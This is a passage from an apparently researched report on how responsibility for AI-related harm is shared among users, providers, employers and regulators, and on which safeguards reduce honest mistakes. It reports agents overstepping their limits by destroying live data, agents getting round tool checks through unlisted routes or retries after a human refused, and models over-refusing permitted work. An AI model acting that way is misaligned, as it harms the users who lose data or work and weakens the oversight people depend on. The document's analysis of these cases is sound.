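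Elish agrees that the operators' actions contributed to both disasters, but argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while showing the technician that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had found a fault in the software, which suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely when reporters need an explanation quickly.

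Elish chose these famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. The idea also does not fit every blamed operator. Although the London summariser had little control over what the AI tool wrote, they were fully able to choose which version to save.

### Putting a competent colleague in the user's place

The *substitution test* helps investigators distinguish a careless person from a bad situation. They ask whether the error would still have happened with someone else of similar skill and training in the same position. *Consequences 7*, a guide to fair treatment after mistakes, credits the idea to Johnston, an airline training captain who proposed it in 1995. According to a guide from Vietnam Airlines, the person who made the error is probably blameless if another competent person could have made it too. Otherwise, investigators should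 consider negligence, unless poor training or some other fault in the system explains the error.

The official version for British hospitals, NHS England's *Being fair tool*, asks whether colleagues with comparable experience *would* have acted in the same way, while the airline asks whether one *could* have. The difference matters for rare slips. Most summarisers would have saved the right file that day, but any of them could have saved the wrong one, and with enough documents somebody eventually will. Under the "would" version, the investigator goes on to ask further questions, such as whether there was a workable procedure to follow and whether there is any sign of recklessness. NHS England reserves the tool for cases where a review of the wider system has raised concerns about an individual.

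The test does not have to give a yes or no answer. Where error rates are known, an investigator can estimate how much replacing the user would help:

share of errors prevented = 1 − (typical colleague's error rate ÷ this user's error rate)

If a user misses 45% of an AI tool's mistakes and a typical colleague misses 40%, replacing the user would prevent only 11% of the errors that get through. If the user misses 10% and a colleague misses 1%, it would prevent 90%. Experiments can measure the colleague's rate, so that investigators who already know the outcome don't have to rely on their own feeling that they would have noticed the mistake. For example, most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, so it would be hard to single out one programmer for blame for doing the same.

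If everyone in an office pastes client records into a free chatbot, each employee passes the substitution test, even though the practice is wrong. Assigning blame therefore also requires asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Economists who study law call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose 2,000 clerks each spend two extra minutes a day checking AI summaries for invented hospital addresses. At £30 an hour, that costs about £440,000 over 220 working days. If the provider could check every address against a list of real hospitals for £50,000, it should. But the provider may be unable to tell that a particular spreadsheet is secret, while the employee uploading it knows. In that case the user can prevent the harm more easily.

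The party that can most easily prevent a harm may have done nothing wrong. For example, a provider that could not have foreseen an odd use of its product may still be best placed to stop the next one. Asking who can most easily prevent a harm helps decide where to direct effort, whereas the substitution test is mainly about blame.

### Voice checks, opioid scores and driver assistance

Hoffmann gives three cases in which human oversight failed, but describing them that way seems to overstate the users' responsibility in all three.

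The first case involves a test that immigrants to the United Kingdom could take to prove they knew English. After the BBC exposed cheating, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for several candidates. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. According to National Audit Office figures quoted in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), ETS treated 97% of 58,459 UK tests as suspicious, classing 58% as invalid and 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results.

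Experts later gave estimates of the method's error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 were wrong.

The two-person rule was a rough substitution test, since a second reviewer considered each recording. About 60% of the flagged tests still ended up invalid. This is weak evidence that any reviewer would have done the same, because some candidates really had cheated and both reviewers presumably knew that the software had flagged the recording. Hoffmann suspects automation bias but notes that it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

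ETS and the Home Office could have caught the problem more easily than the reviewers could. A reviewer who judged one recording at a time might never have learned that the software flagged nearly all of them. Anyone at ETS or the Home Office who saw the total could have noticed that the flag hardly separated suspicious candidates from the rest. A trial on a few hundred recordings of known speakers could have measured the error rate before anyone lost a visa.

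NarxCare, the second case, is an American tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse and overdose. The company says the score should inform doctors' decisions, not replace them. But Hoffmann reports that many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and that in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the scores closely, and some patients with a legitimate need go without pain relief.

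These doctors may follow a score even when they are sure it is wrong, because prescribing against a high score could end their careers, while refusing a patient in pain carries little personal risk. Other competent doctors would face the same choice, so training doctors to be more sceptical would probably achieve little. Legislators could prevent more of the harm by protecting doctors who record a sound medical reason for disregarding the score. Hoffmann does not say how many patients have lost treatment they needed or how many overdoses the caution may have prevented, so the case is better evidence about who has control than about whether the tool does more harm than good.

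The third case, driver assistance, is harder to judge. The software steers and brakes while the driver watches and stays ready to take over, which people struggle to do for long periods. According to Hoffmann, the US road safety regulator attributed drivers' complacency at least partly to manufacturers' design choices. The regulator also found many crashes in which the software had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

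No substitute driver could be expected to do much with only one second to take over from the software. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 31 metres in that time. MITRE's *The Cult of AI* adds that a driver who suddenly has to take over may not know why the software disengaged, and that drivers overestimate how quickly they can respond to rare events.

A driver who had been watching the road might have seen a parked fire engine long before the software handed back control, so the late handover does not settle what the driver should have done earlier. Most people in the driver's place would probably let their attention drift too, but many would not choose to start a film. Manufacturers can reduce both problems by monitoring whether drivers are paying attention. They can also avoid mixed messages. Elish quotes Elon Musk, who said of Tesla's steering software in 2015, "It's almost to the point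 where you can take your hands off", but insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

### Products that did not work as sold

Talk of misuse assumes that there was a correct way to use the product. Raji and colleagues argue that many AI systems simply did not work, and that critics and lawmakers often overlook this because they take vendors' claims for granted. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four groups:

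- impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal
- engineering failures, such as training a system on corrupt data
- failures after release, when real conditions differ from those in testing
- failures of communication, when sellers overstate what a product can do

When a product is meant to do an impossible task, the user can avoid failure only by refusing to use it. A buyer might refuse if the evidence were available, but the vendor usually knows more about the system than the customer does. Raji and colleagues therefore see these cases as ordinary product failures, to which laws on deceptive selling and defective goods might already apply.

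Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, is a less extreme example. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the service's default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of police photographs, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence level of 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the service with levels of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was buried in manuals. At least one police customer said it did not know it needed to change the setting. Amazon could have protected every police force by choosing a stricter default for them.

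In other cases in the same paper, the users seem more at fault. In one year, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their face-recognition searches, which greatly increased the chance of a false match. Raji and colleagues still assign part of the responsibility to designers, who could have made the software warn about such images or reject them. Changing the software may well have been the easiest remedy, but an officer who knows that a photograph is too poor to use can tell without a warning that the match is unreliable.

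Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection cannot show what share of all incidents comes from defective products. It also predates ChatGPT. The argument is harder to apply to today's general-purpose models, which plainly work for many tasks. A chatbot that summarises letters well may still be unsafe for choosing a drug dose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that harm can follow when users misunderstand what such a model can reliably do or get poor guidance about it. It also notes that this reliability is difficult to establish, and users can hardly be expected to know limits that the model's maker does not know.

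### Who answers for an incident

Operators do not always take the blame for AI incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. Only 48 had any report that editors had tagged as a response, and only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements from a developer or deployer, which the tag was meant for. When companies commented in other ways, such as in answer to a journalist, they often blamed a third party or the user. For example, after a hospital tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

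Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a tagged response. Most of the incidents where neither was known involved deepfakes, and many of the responses to them came from victims, parents and politicians, who could not ask a company for an answer.

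Blame also moved away from users in one group of incidents. After several Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists began to ask why Tesla was allowed to sell the system rather than what was wrong with the driver. The crashes were in effect a public substitution test, since the drivers differed but the accidents were much the same. Richards and colleagues studied what people said after incidents, not who was at fault, and their 48 cases, drawn from an archive built on press reports, are too few to establish a general rule. The cases do suggest that users are easiest to blame when an incident looks like the first of its kind.

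### The responsibility that users keep

Reason himself came to think that attention to systems could go too far. In a later book chapter, *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, he describes the death of an 18-year-old leukaemia patient in Nottingham in 2001. Two junior doctors injected the patient's spine with a drug that should have gone into a vein. The hospital had many safeguards against this error, but these failed at several levels. The supervising doctor had been in his post for three days.

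That doctor also read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not where to inject it. He missed the warning on the syringe and did not understand why his colleague asked whether the drug really went into the spine. If he had heeded the label or the question, the patient would probably have lived. A bad system made the error likely, but the people giving the drug still had chances to stop it.

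Junior staff can rarely redesign a hospital, so James Reason wants them to learn to recognise dangerous situations. They rate the risk from their own condition, the setting and the task on a scale of 1 to 3, and become wary when the total reaches 6. A tired clerk (3) who keeps getting interrupted (2) while using an unfamiliar AI summariser (3) would score 8 and should ask for help. This only works if the employer lets the clerk stop. Nurses who took a course based on the idea mostly liked it, but that does not show they made fewer errors.

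Users may also be the only people who know that a tool is failing. The chapter cites a study of 26 nurses who dealt with 93% of the problems they met with quick local fixes, which got patients treated but left the cause in place. An employee who silently corrects an AI tool's mistakes every morning does the same. The employee could report the mistakes in a few minutes, with less effort than anyone else could.

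It is less certain that removing responsibility would make people careless. Someone who faces no consequences for an error has only conscience as a reason to look for it. But NarxCare shows that heavy consequences can also produce bad decisions, when doctors are penalised for one kind of error and patients bear the harm of the other. Blame also gives people a reason to hide mistakes that others could learn from. Reason would blame people only for conduct that their colleagues would recognise as blameworthy, but offers no measurements of how care changes as blame decreases.

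Some of the users described earlier remain responsible under both questions. A lawyer who apologised for one invented case and then filed another could have prevented the second error with a one-minute lookup, and most lawyers would surely have made that effort. Alexey Grigorev could probably have protected his course platform for a few dollars a month by keeping his two projects separate. Jason Lemkin is easier to excuse, because most of Replit's target customers would probably have missed the shared database too, and Replit could remove that danger for all of them.

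Good-faith users still often take part in AI failures, but these objections make it much harder to claim that they are the main cause. In many cases, a competent person in the user's place would have made the same mistake, and a provider, employer or legislator could have prevented it more easily. This doesn't mean that attackers are to blame instead. The designers of the English-test check and the legislators who made doctors consult NarxCare presumably meant well too, so honest mistakes could still cause a large share of the harm even if users made only a minority of them.

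## Designing models and interfaces for users who make mistakes

Providers built many of their safeguards to stop attackers, and these do little about honest mistakes. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests reacts to signs that the user means harm. A filter against prompt injection searches web pages and emails for instructions planted by an outsider. In the rebuilt Replit case, an ordinary repair request led to the loss of live data, with no bad intent or planted instruction to detect. Wang and colleagues point out that both signs were also absent from all their other rebuilt incidents without an attacker.

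Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra also covers destructive changes the user did not ask for, and can pause the agent. This could help when an agent exceeds its instructions, but probably not when following them causes the loss.

### The cost of stricter refusals

Stricter refusals can leave good-faith users worse off. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, states that the new safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. OpenAI concedes that this can create friction for harmless users, and lets them retry on a less capable model.

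Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a weaker model answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while customers who connected their software directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi writes that Anthropic also limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users, and then reversed that decision. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Still, people can hardly adjust their trust in an answer if they don't know that the provider has weakened it.

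A stricter filter mostly burdens honest users because there are so many of them. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 requests come from people who intend harm. A filter that stops nine of those and wrongly flags 1 in 200 of the other requests blocks about 500 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that stops all ten but wrongly flags 1 in 100 blocks about 1,000. Stopping one more attacker therefore means blocking about 500 more legitimate requests, which may be justified if the attacker wants a biological weapon and unjustified if they want to send spam.

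Providers now publish figures on *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside their results on harmful ones. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both results can improve together, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. Neither figure measures whether legitimate users put too much trust in the answers they get.

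### Uncertainty, sources and explanations

A model can help users by indicating which of its answers are doubtful. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people take plain statements as confident, and that the raters whose preferences are used to train models often favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. They suggest training models to express doubt in words or with a confidence score.

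Suppose 10 of a tool's 100 answers are wrong, and it marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones. As in the earlier example, a check takes £2 worth of time and catches 75% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the checker £100. Checking a marked answer prevents an average loss of £30. Checking an unmarked one prevents an average loss of £1.88, which is less than the check costs. A sensible user therefore checks only the 20 marked answers and catches six errors on average, compared with 7.5 from checking all 100.

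The tool has to mark the answers that are most likely to be wrong. If it marked 20 answers at random, they would include about two of the ten errors, and a user who trusted the marks would catch only one or two. Marking every answer would be no better than marking none, so a standard disclaimer under each reply probably achieves little. Ibrahim and colleagues say that experiments have shown that uncertainty indicators affect reliance, but that it is still difficult to calculate a language model's uncertainty reliably.

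Listing sources can also help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 question-answering experiment in which people over-relied less on a model that listed its sources. The model did not explain how the sources supported its answers, so readers had to work that out. The physicians who used CORA often failed to do this. A quotation beside each claim would presumably make it easier, but neither links nor quotations show what an answer leaves out.

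Explanations are riskier because a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A reader who takes fluent reasons as a sign of competence will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. It also cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

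Explanations make checking faster for some questions but not others. If a chatbot claims that a contract allows early termination and points to clause 14, the reader can check that clause in a minute. But if it claims that nothing in the contract forbids early termination, the reader still has to read the whole contract, however many reasons the chatbot gives.

Showing only part of the AI's work seems a poor compromise. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people who saw a partial solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but more than those who saw the complete solution. A 2023 proposal instead has the system give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. This removes the single answer that a user might accept without thinking, but gives them more to read.

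### Questions before answers

A model can only use the facts it has, and the volunteers in the Oxford trial often left out important ones. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result. The company warns that the model may therefore stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on.

A question is worth asking when the chance that the answer changes the result, multiplied by the harm of getting it wrong, exceeds the harm of interrupting the user. Consider the user who told an agent to "clean up old branches". If there was a 20% chance that they meant only the copies on their own machine, and restoring the shared ones would take three hours, asking would save 36 minutes on average and take perhaps one minute. A question with a 1% chance of preventing ten minutes of extra work would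 save only six seconds on average. If an agent asks both kinds of question, the user will soon start answering without reading them.

The system can also ask for the user's opinion before showing any advice. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a measure that interrupts a quick judgement to make someone think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety practices in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out". In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

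Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low "need for cognition", who take little pleasure in hard thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues identify such people as more likely to over-rely on AI, so forcing functions may be least effective for the people who most need them. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse.

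Forcing users to form an opinion before they see the AI's answer also reduces the time the tool can save. If forming an opinion takes eight minutes of a ten-minute task, the tool saves at most two. That can be reasonable for a cancer diagnosis, but few people would accept it for every email. A long conversation may also have no single point at which the user could commit to an answer.

### Warnings about a hazard

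Agents can overlook a visible danger. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 164 harmful sessions by two of the agents they tested. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of empty files. Neither agent named the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions.

The researchers then tested whether a warning would help. For each of the five models, they took the 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents in which it had caused harm most consistently, and added a note after every result that the agent's tools returned. In the Replit rebuild, the note warned that the tests drop the production database. Other sessions had a different note or a change to the task:

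| Change to the session | Sessions with harm, from best to worst model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Note of the same length that does not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| Note giving the fact without its consequence | 58–82% |
| Note giving the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The user's rule, repeated in the request | 67–80% |
| A safe method available, but not mentioned in the request | 67–100% |
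| The safe method named in the request | 17–60% |

The warning lowered harm for all five models. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%), compared with 58% when the note gave the fact without its consequence. The unrelated note had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the warning's content, not the interruption. The last three rows cover only incidents that had a rule or a safe method, so small differences between rows mean little.

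A warning does not stop every agent. When Wang and colleagues replayed the harmful steps, changing one thing at a time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still took the harmful step in 22 of its 49 sessions with a warning immediately before it.

The researchers also knew each hazard in advance, but a provider usually will not. Software can detect some hazards. For example, a test program could check whether its database address matches the live one, and a cloud tool could count the live servers that a command would delete. But users will get no warning about a hazard that nobody has thought of, like the empty iCloud placeholders before that incident.

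### Limits on what an agent can do

A permission limit works even if the agent doesn't understand the danger. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the passwords for live systems in an account that the agent cannot use. An agent that runs destructive tests can then destroy only test data. The table above suggests that this separation should be the default, because agents mostly ignored a safe method that the request did not name. Separation has drawbacks, since someone has to maintain a second database and some faults appear only with real data. Anthropic describes a similar problem with *sandboxes*, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer. They are safe, but someone has to configure each new capability.

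Whether users grant narrow permissions also depends on how the program offers them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called Conleash, which reuses an approval only within set boundaries. Of the study's 16 participants, 13 had previously chosen "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. With Conleash, they gave limited permissions 46% of the time, about 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary interface. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that people grant too much partly because a narrower choice is hard to make.

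Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes that get past every other measure. A program can move files to a recycling bin instead of erasing them, or save a copy of a database before changing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it cannot. Of the 72 incidents of real harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued, 32 mainly involved data loss, which a working backup could largely have repaired. Another 10 involved disclosure, which a backup cannot undo. Keeping copies also takes storage and preserves data that someone wanted to delete.

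Wang and colleagues tested defences from the original incident reports and the vendors' fixes. They also tried most of them against an *adaptive variant*, in which the same harmful action took a different form. Added up across the five models, the results are:

| Defence | Sessions with harm | With adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
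| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

Each defence faced a different set of incidents, some with attackers, so the table is not a fair ranking. The checks on tools failed most often when they matched the wording of an action rather than its effect. In one rebuild, a check blocked a list of web addresses, and an agent fetched the same data from an unlisted address. An agent trying to finish a task may get round a check even when a good-faith user has no wish to do so. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests from an agent, which then tried another approach.

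Data-flow tracking labels information by its origin and restricts where it can go. This helps against leaks and planted instructions, but presumably helps less when an agent deletes the wrong folder. Confirmation applies to more kinds of failure, but it reduced GPT-5.6-luna's task completion rate from 40% to 26%, perhaps because the agent stopped and waited. The other four models had higher completion rates with confirmation than with no defence, though on a different mix of tasks.

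### Simulated and real confirmation

The simulated user stopped all the harm because it approved only actions the task had asked for. It never got tired or guessed that an unexpected command was probably fine, so the result shows what confirmation could achieve with a nearly perfect reviewer. Even then, observing no harm in 27 sessions per model is compatible with a true harm rate as high as about 12%.

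Yan (2026) tested real people on a similar job in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The simulated user would have refused all seven.

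People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the seven actions. In a second group, a language model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participants. It referred all seven, but the participants approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals were probably harmless, since almost everyone allowed an extra call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the first group still approved about a third of the other six.

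A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worst, stopping only 40% of the seven actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the requests they saw. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, although Yan did not test that explanation. Yan put all the later recruits into this group to even out the numbers, so assignment was not completely random. No real money or files were at stake, but the participants also had little reason to hurry.

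Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, did much worse than Yan's participants. One likely reason is that Yan described every action in plain language, while programming agents often show only the raw command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command. Among the 290 reports of damaged files that Zhong and colleagues examined, automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31.

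A better prompt would describe what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that prompts restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to the exact action and show the combined consequence of several steps. For instance, an agent with permission to read a payroll file and send email could disclose everyone's salary by doing both. In the Replit case, "run the tests" could become "delete and rebuild the live table of 1,206 executives". Agents responded well to warnings of that kind, but people might not if they see them forty times a day.

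Another answer is to ask people less often. Claude Code does this with an automated check, which Anthropic found blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen, including 800 that the testers approved. Adding the testers' review would have caught only six more. However, the comparison used only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

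Automated reviewers can over-rely on other tools too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in software using notes from an analysis program. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, which lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did no significant damage because the models checked them. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. An automated check on an agent might similarly accept a project note that wrongly says the tests use a temporary database.

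### Measuring over-reliance before release

A provider cannot tell how well any of these measures works by testing the model alone, because over-reliance is user behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual experiments, in which someone accepts or rejects one piece of advice, do not suit chatbots. A long conversation may not contain a single decision to record. A user may keep half of an answer and rewrite the rest, and some questions, such as whether to change careers, have no established correct answer.

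For tasks with right answers, they suggest planting errors. A provider could give 300 office workers summaries with known mistakes, half in the current interface and half in a new one, and count the mistakes the workers miss. It should also count the correct statements they reject, because an interface that made people suspicious of everything would otherwise look like a success. The provider could also record how often people open a source or ask a follow-up question, since someone who accepts every answer without checking may have been right only by luck.

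The same data can produce a *calibration curve*, which compares how often people accept answers with how often those answers are right. Suppose users accept 90% of answers on topics where the model is right 95% of the time, and 85% on topics where it is right half the time. They have barely noticed the difference in accuracy, and the provider knows that an uncertainty warning would be most useful on the second group of topics.

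For writing tasks, researchers can measure how much of the model's text remains in the final version, and whether early suggestions shape what the user does later. These measures show influence, but not whether it was bad. For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring outcomes, days or weeks later if necessary. They define over-reliance here as relying on the model and not achieving the desired result. That seems too broad, since a person can follow excellent advice about a job interview and still not get the job. Comparing outcomes for groups with and without the model would help to distinguish the effect of the advice from chance.

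The evaluations that providers publish before a release mostly measure the model's behavior rather than the user's. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 could finish difficult tasks without overwriting a user's changes. The largest version, Sol, scored 0.83 out of 1 for avoiding overwrites but only 0.44 for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly. The second score matters because an agent that did nothing would get full marks on the first. OpenAI also tested whether the model asked for confirmation when it should. All three versions scored at least 0.98 for payments and important messages, and 0.93 or 0.94 for other actions. These scores measure whether the model asks, but asking does little to help users who approve by habit.

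For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added tests in realistic workplace settings for data loss, unauthorised transactions and excessive access, and found fewer such actions than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested whether the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance in users under 18. This second test is closer to Ibrahim and colleagues' concern, but it assesses the model's replies, not what happens to those users. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues propose because it tested people. A provider could similarly test people by planting a false sentence in a medical summary.

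## Oversight by employers, professions and regulators

Employers, professional bodies and regulators control workloads, training, penalties and what happens to people who admit a mistake. For example, a provider can measure how many planted errors people miss in a medical summary, but the medical practice that buys the tool decides how many summaries a clerk has to process in a morning. These three groups have made many rules about AI since 2023, but it is often unclear whether the rules prevent errors or just assign responsibility for them.

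### What employers can change

Many employees keep using outside AI tools after their employer bans them. In one 2026 survey, 66% of office workers said they secretly used banned tools. Goyal argues that bans make a business less secure. The usual worry is that employees will switch from work laptops to personal phones, where the employer can't see a leak or help contain it.

A figure like 66% shows that bans leave a lot of use in place. It does not show that they make things worse, because it gives no baseline from before the ban. A ban reduces the total risk if:

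share of users who carry on × risk of hidden use relative to open use < 1

If 40% of staff keep using a banned tool, hidden use would have to be 2.5 times as risky per person as open use to cancel out the ban's benefit. If 80% keep using it, 1.25 times would be enough. An employer that bans a tool without offering another is probably closer to the 80% case, because staff still have the same work to do.

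When an employer approves an alternative to public AI tools, the data go to a provider it has a contract with. The employer can keep records and switch off access when someone leaves. People may trust the answers just as much as before, and approval could even make a wrong answer look more reliable. Some employees also use public tools alongside their employer's.

Monitoring mainly informs the employer. If it shows that 40 analysts upload complaint files to a chatbot every week, the employer learns that the approved assistant cannot do a job the analysts need done. It is harder to tell whether monitoring also makes staff more careful. If recorded use falls after the employer announces monitoring, staff may have stopped using the chatbot, or they may have switched to using it on their own phones.

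Data-loss filters work at the moment of the mistake, so they can help someone who knows the rule but has not noticed a client's name in row 300 of a spreadsheet. Verizon's records show that such software often detects sensitive material being sent to AI tools, but not how many leaks it prevented. Filters that block legitimate work also lead people to bypass them, as when employees in the 2014 study of workarounds had senders disguise files. Filters on outgoing data also do not catch wrong answers from the AI tool.

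Training is the only one of the five measures aimed directly at over-reliance, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hoffmann reports that people with low AI literacy rely more on AI recommendations, while people with high literacy distrust them excessively and make less accurate decisions. She cites one experiment for this. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose treatments for depressed patients described in short vignettes, with or without a recommendation from a machine-learning model. The recommendations did not significantly improve how well the clinicians' choices matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

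The researchers varied the recommendations and their explanations, but not how much the clinicians knew about AI. Clinicians who knew more may have differed in other ways, so the experiment does not show that a course on AI would make trusting staff too suspicious.

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, by contrast, sceptics were more accurate overall. Both results can be true, because suspicion helps only when the tool is wrong often enough. Suppose a course makes staff catch 20 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also reject 5 more of every 100 right ones. If the tool is wrong 30% of the time, staff would catch six more wrong answers and reject 3.5 more right ones in every 100 answers. If it is wrong 10% of the time, they would catch two more and wrongly reject 4.5 more. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the course helps only when more than 20% of answers are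 wrong. Teaching staff where a particular tool fails, for example that it leaves out allergies, would presumably work better than urging general caution.

### Court rules and penalties

American lawyers are already responsible for what they sign, but some courts now require an explicit check of citations. UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The library sees the amendment as a sign of how much work invented cases create for court staff.

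A certification of this kind could help people who represent themselves and don't know that chatbots invent cases, because they would learn of the problem before a judge raises it. It will do less for lawyers who sign out of habit, as programmers approve permission prompts, or who check one AI tool's citations with another. A rule requiring a link to each decision would be harder to satisfy without looking up the decisions.

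Penalties vary widely. UNC Law Library finds that the attention courts pay to invented cases depends on how the responsible person behaved and how widespread the fabrications were. Lawyers have had plenty of warning, since other courts had cited *Mata v. Avianca* 289 times by June 2026, according to Lexis.

After that decision, the total number of recorded American cases rose steeply through 2025. Worldwide cases declined during 2026, but that decline may shrink as late entries arrive. The American rise does not show that penalties are useless, because many more people were probably using AI to write filings by 2025, and opponents and judges had learned to look for invented cases. The total could have risen even if each user had become more careful.

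Florida's rule could provide a better test. Researchers could take random filings from Florida and from similar states, before and after the rule took effect, and look up every citation. If invented cases fell from 10 to 6 per 1,000 filings in Florida and from 10 to 8 elsewhere, the rule would plausibly account for half of Florida's improvement. Counting court decisions about invented cases would be less reliable, because the rule may also make clerks check more often, which could increase the number of invented cases that courts catch even if the total fell.

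Fines can also discourage honesty. A lawyer who finds an invented case after filing can correct it and risk a fine, or say nothing and hope the opponent misses it.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the organisations that build and deploy AI systems, and five of those duties are relevant to honest mistakes. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI softened one of the five and postponed three (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

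| Duty | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Providers of high-risk systems assess and reduce risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems design them so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
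| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems follow the instructions and assign suitable overseers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

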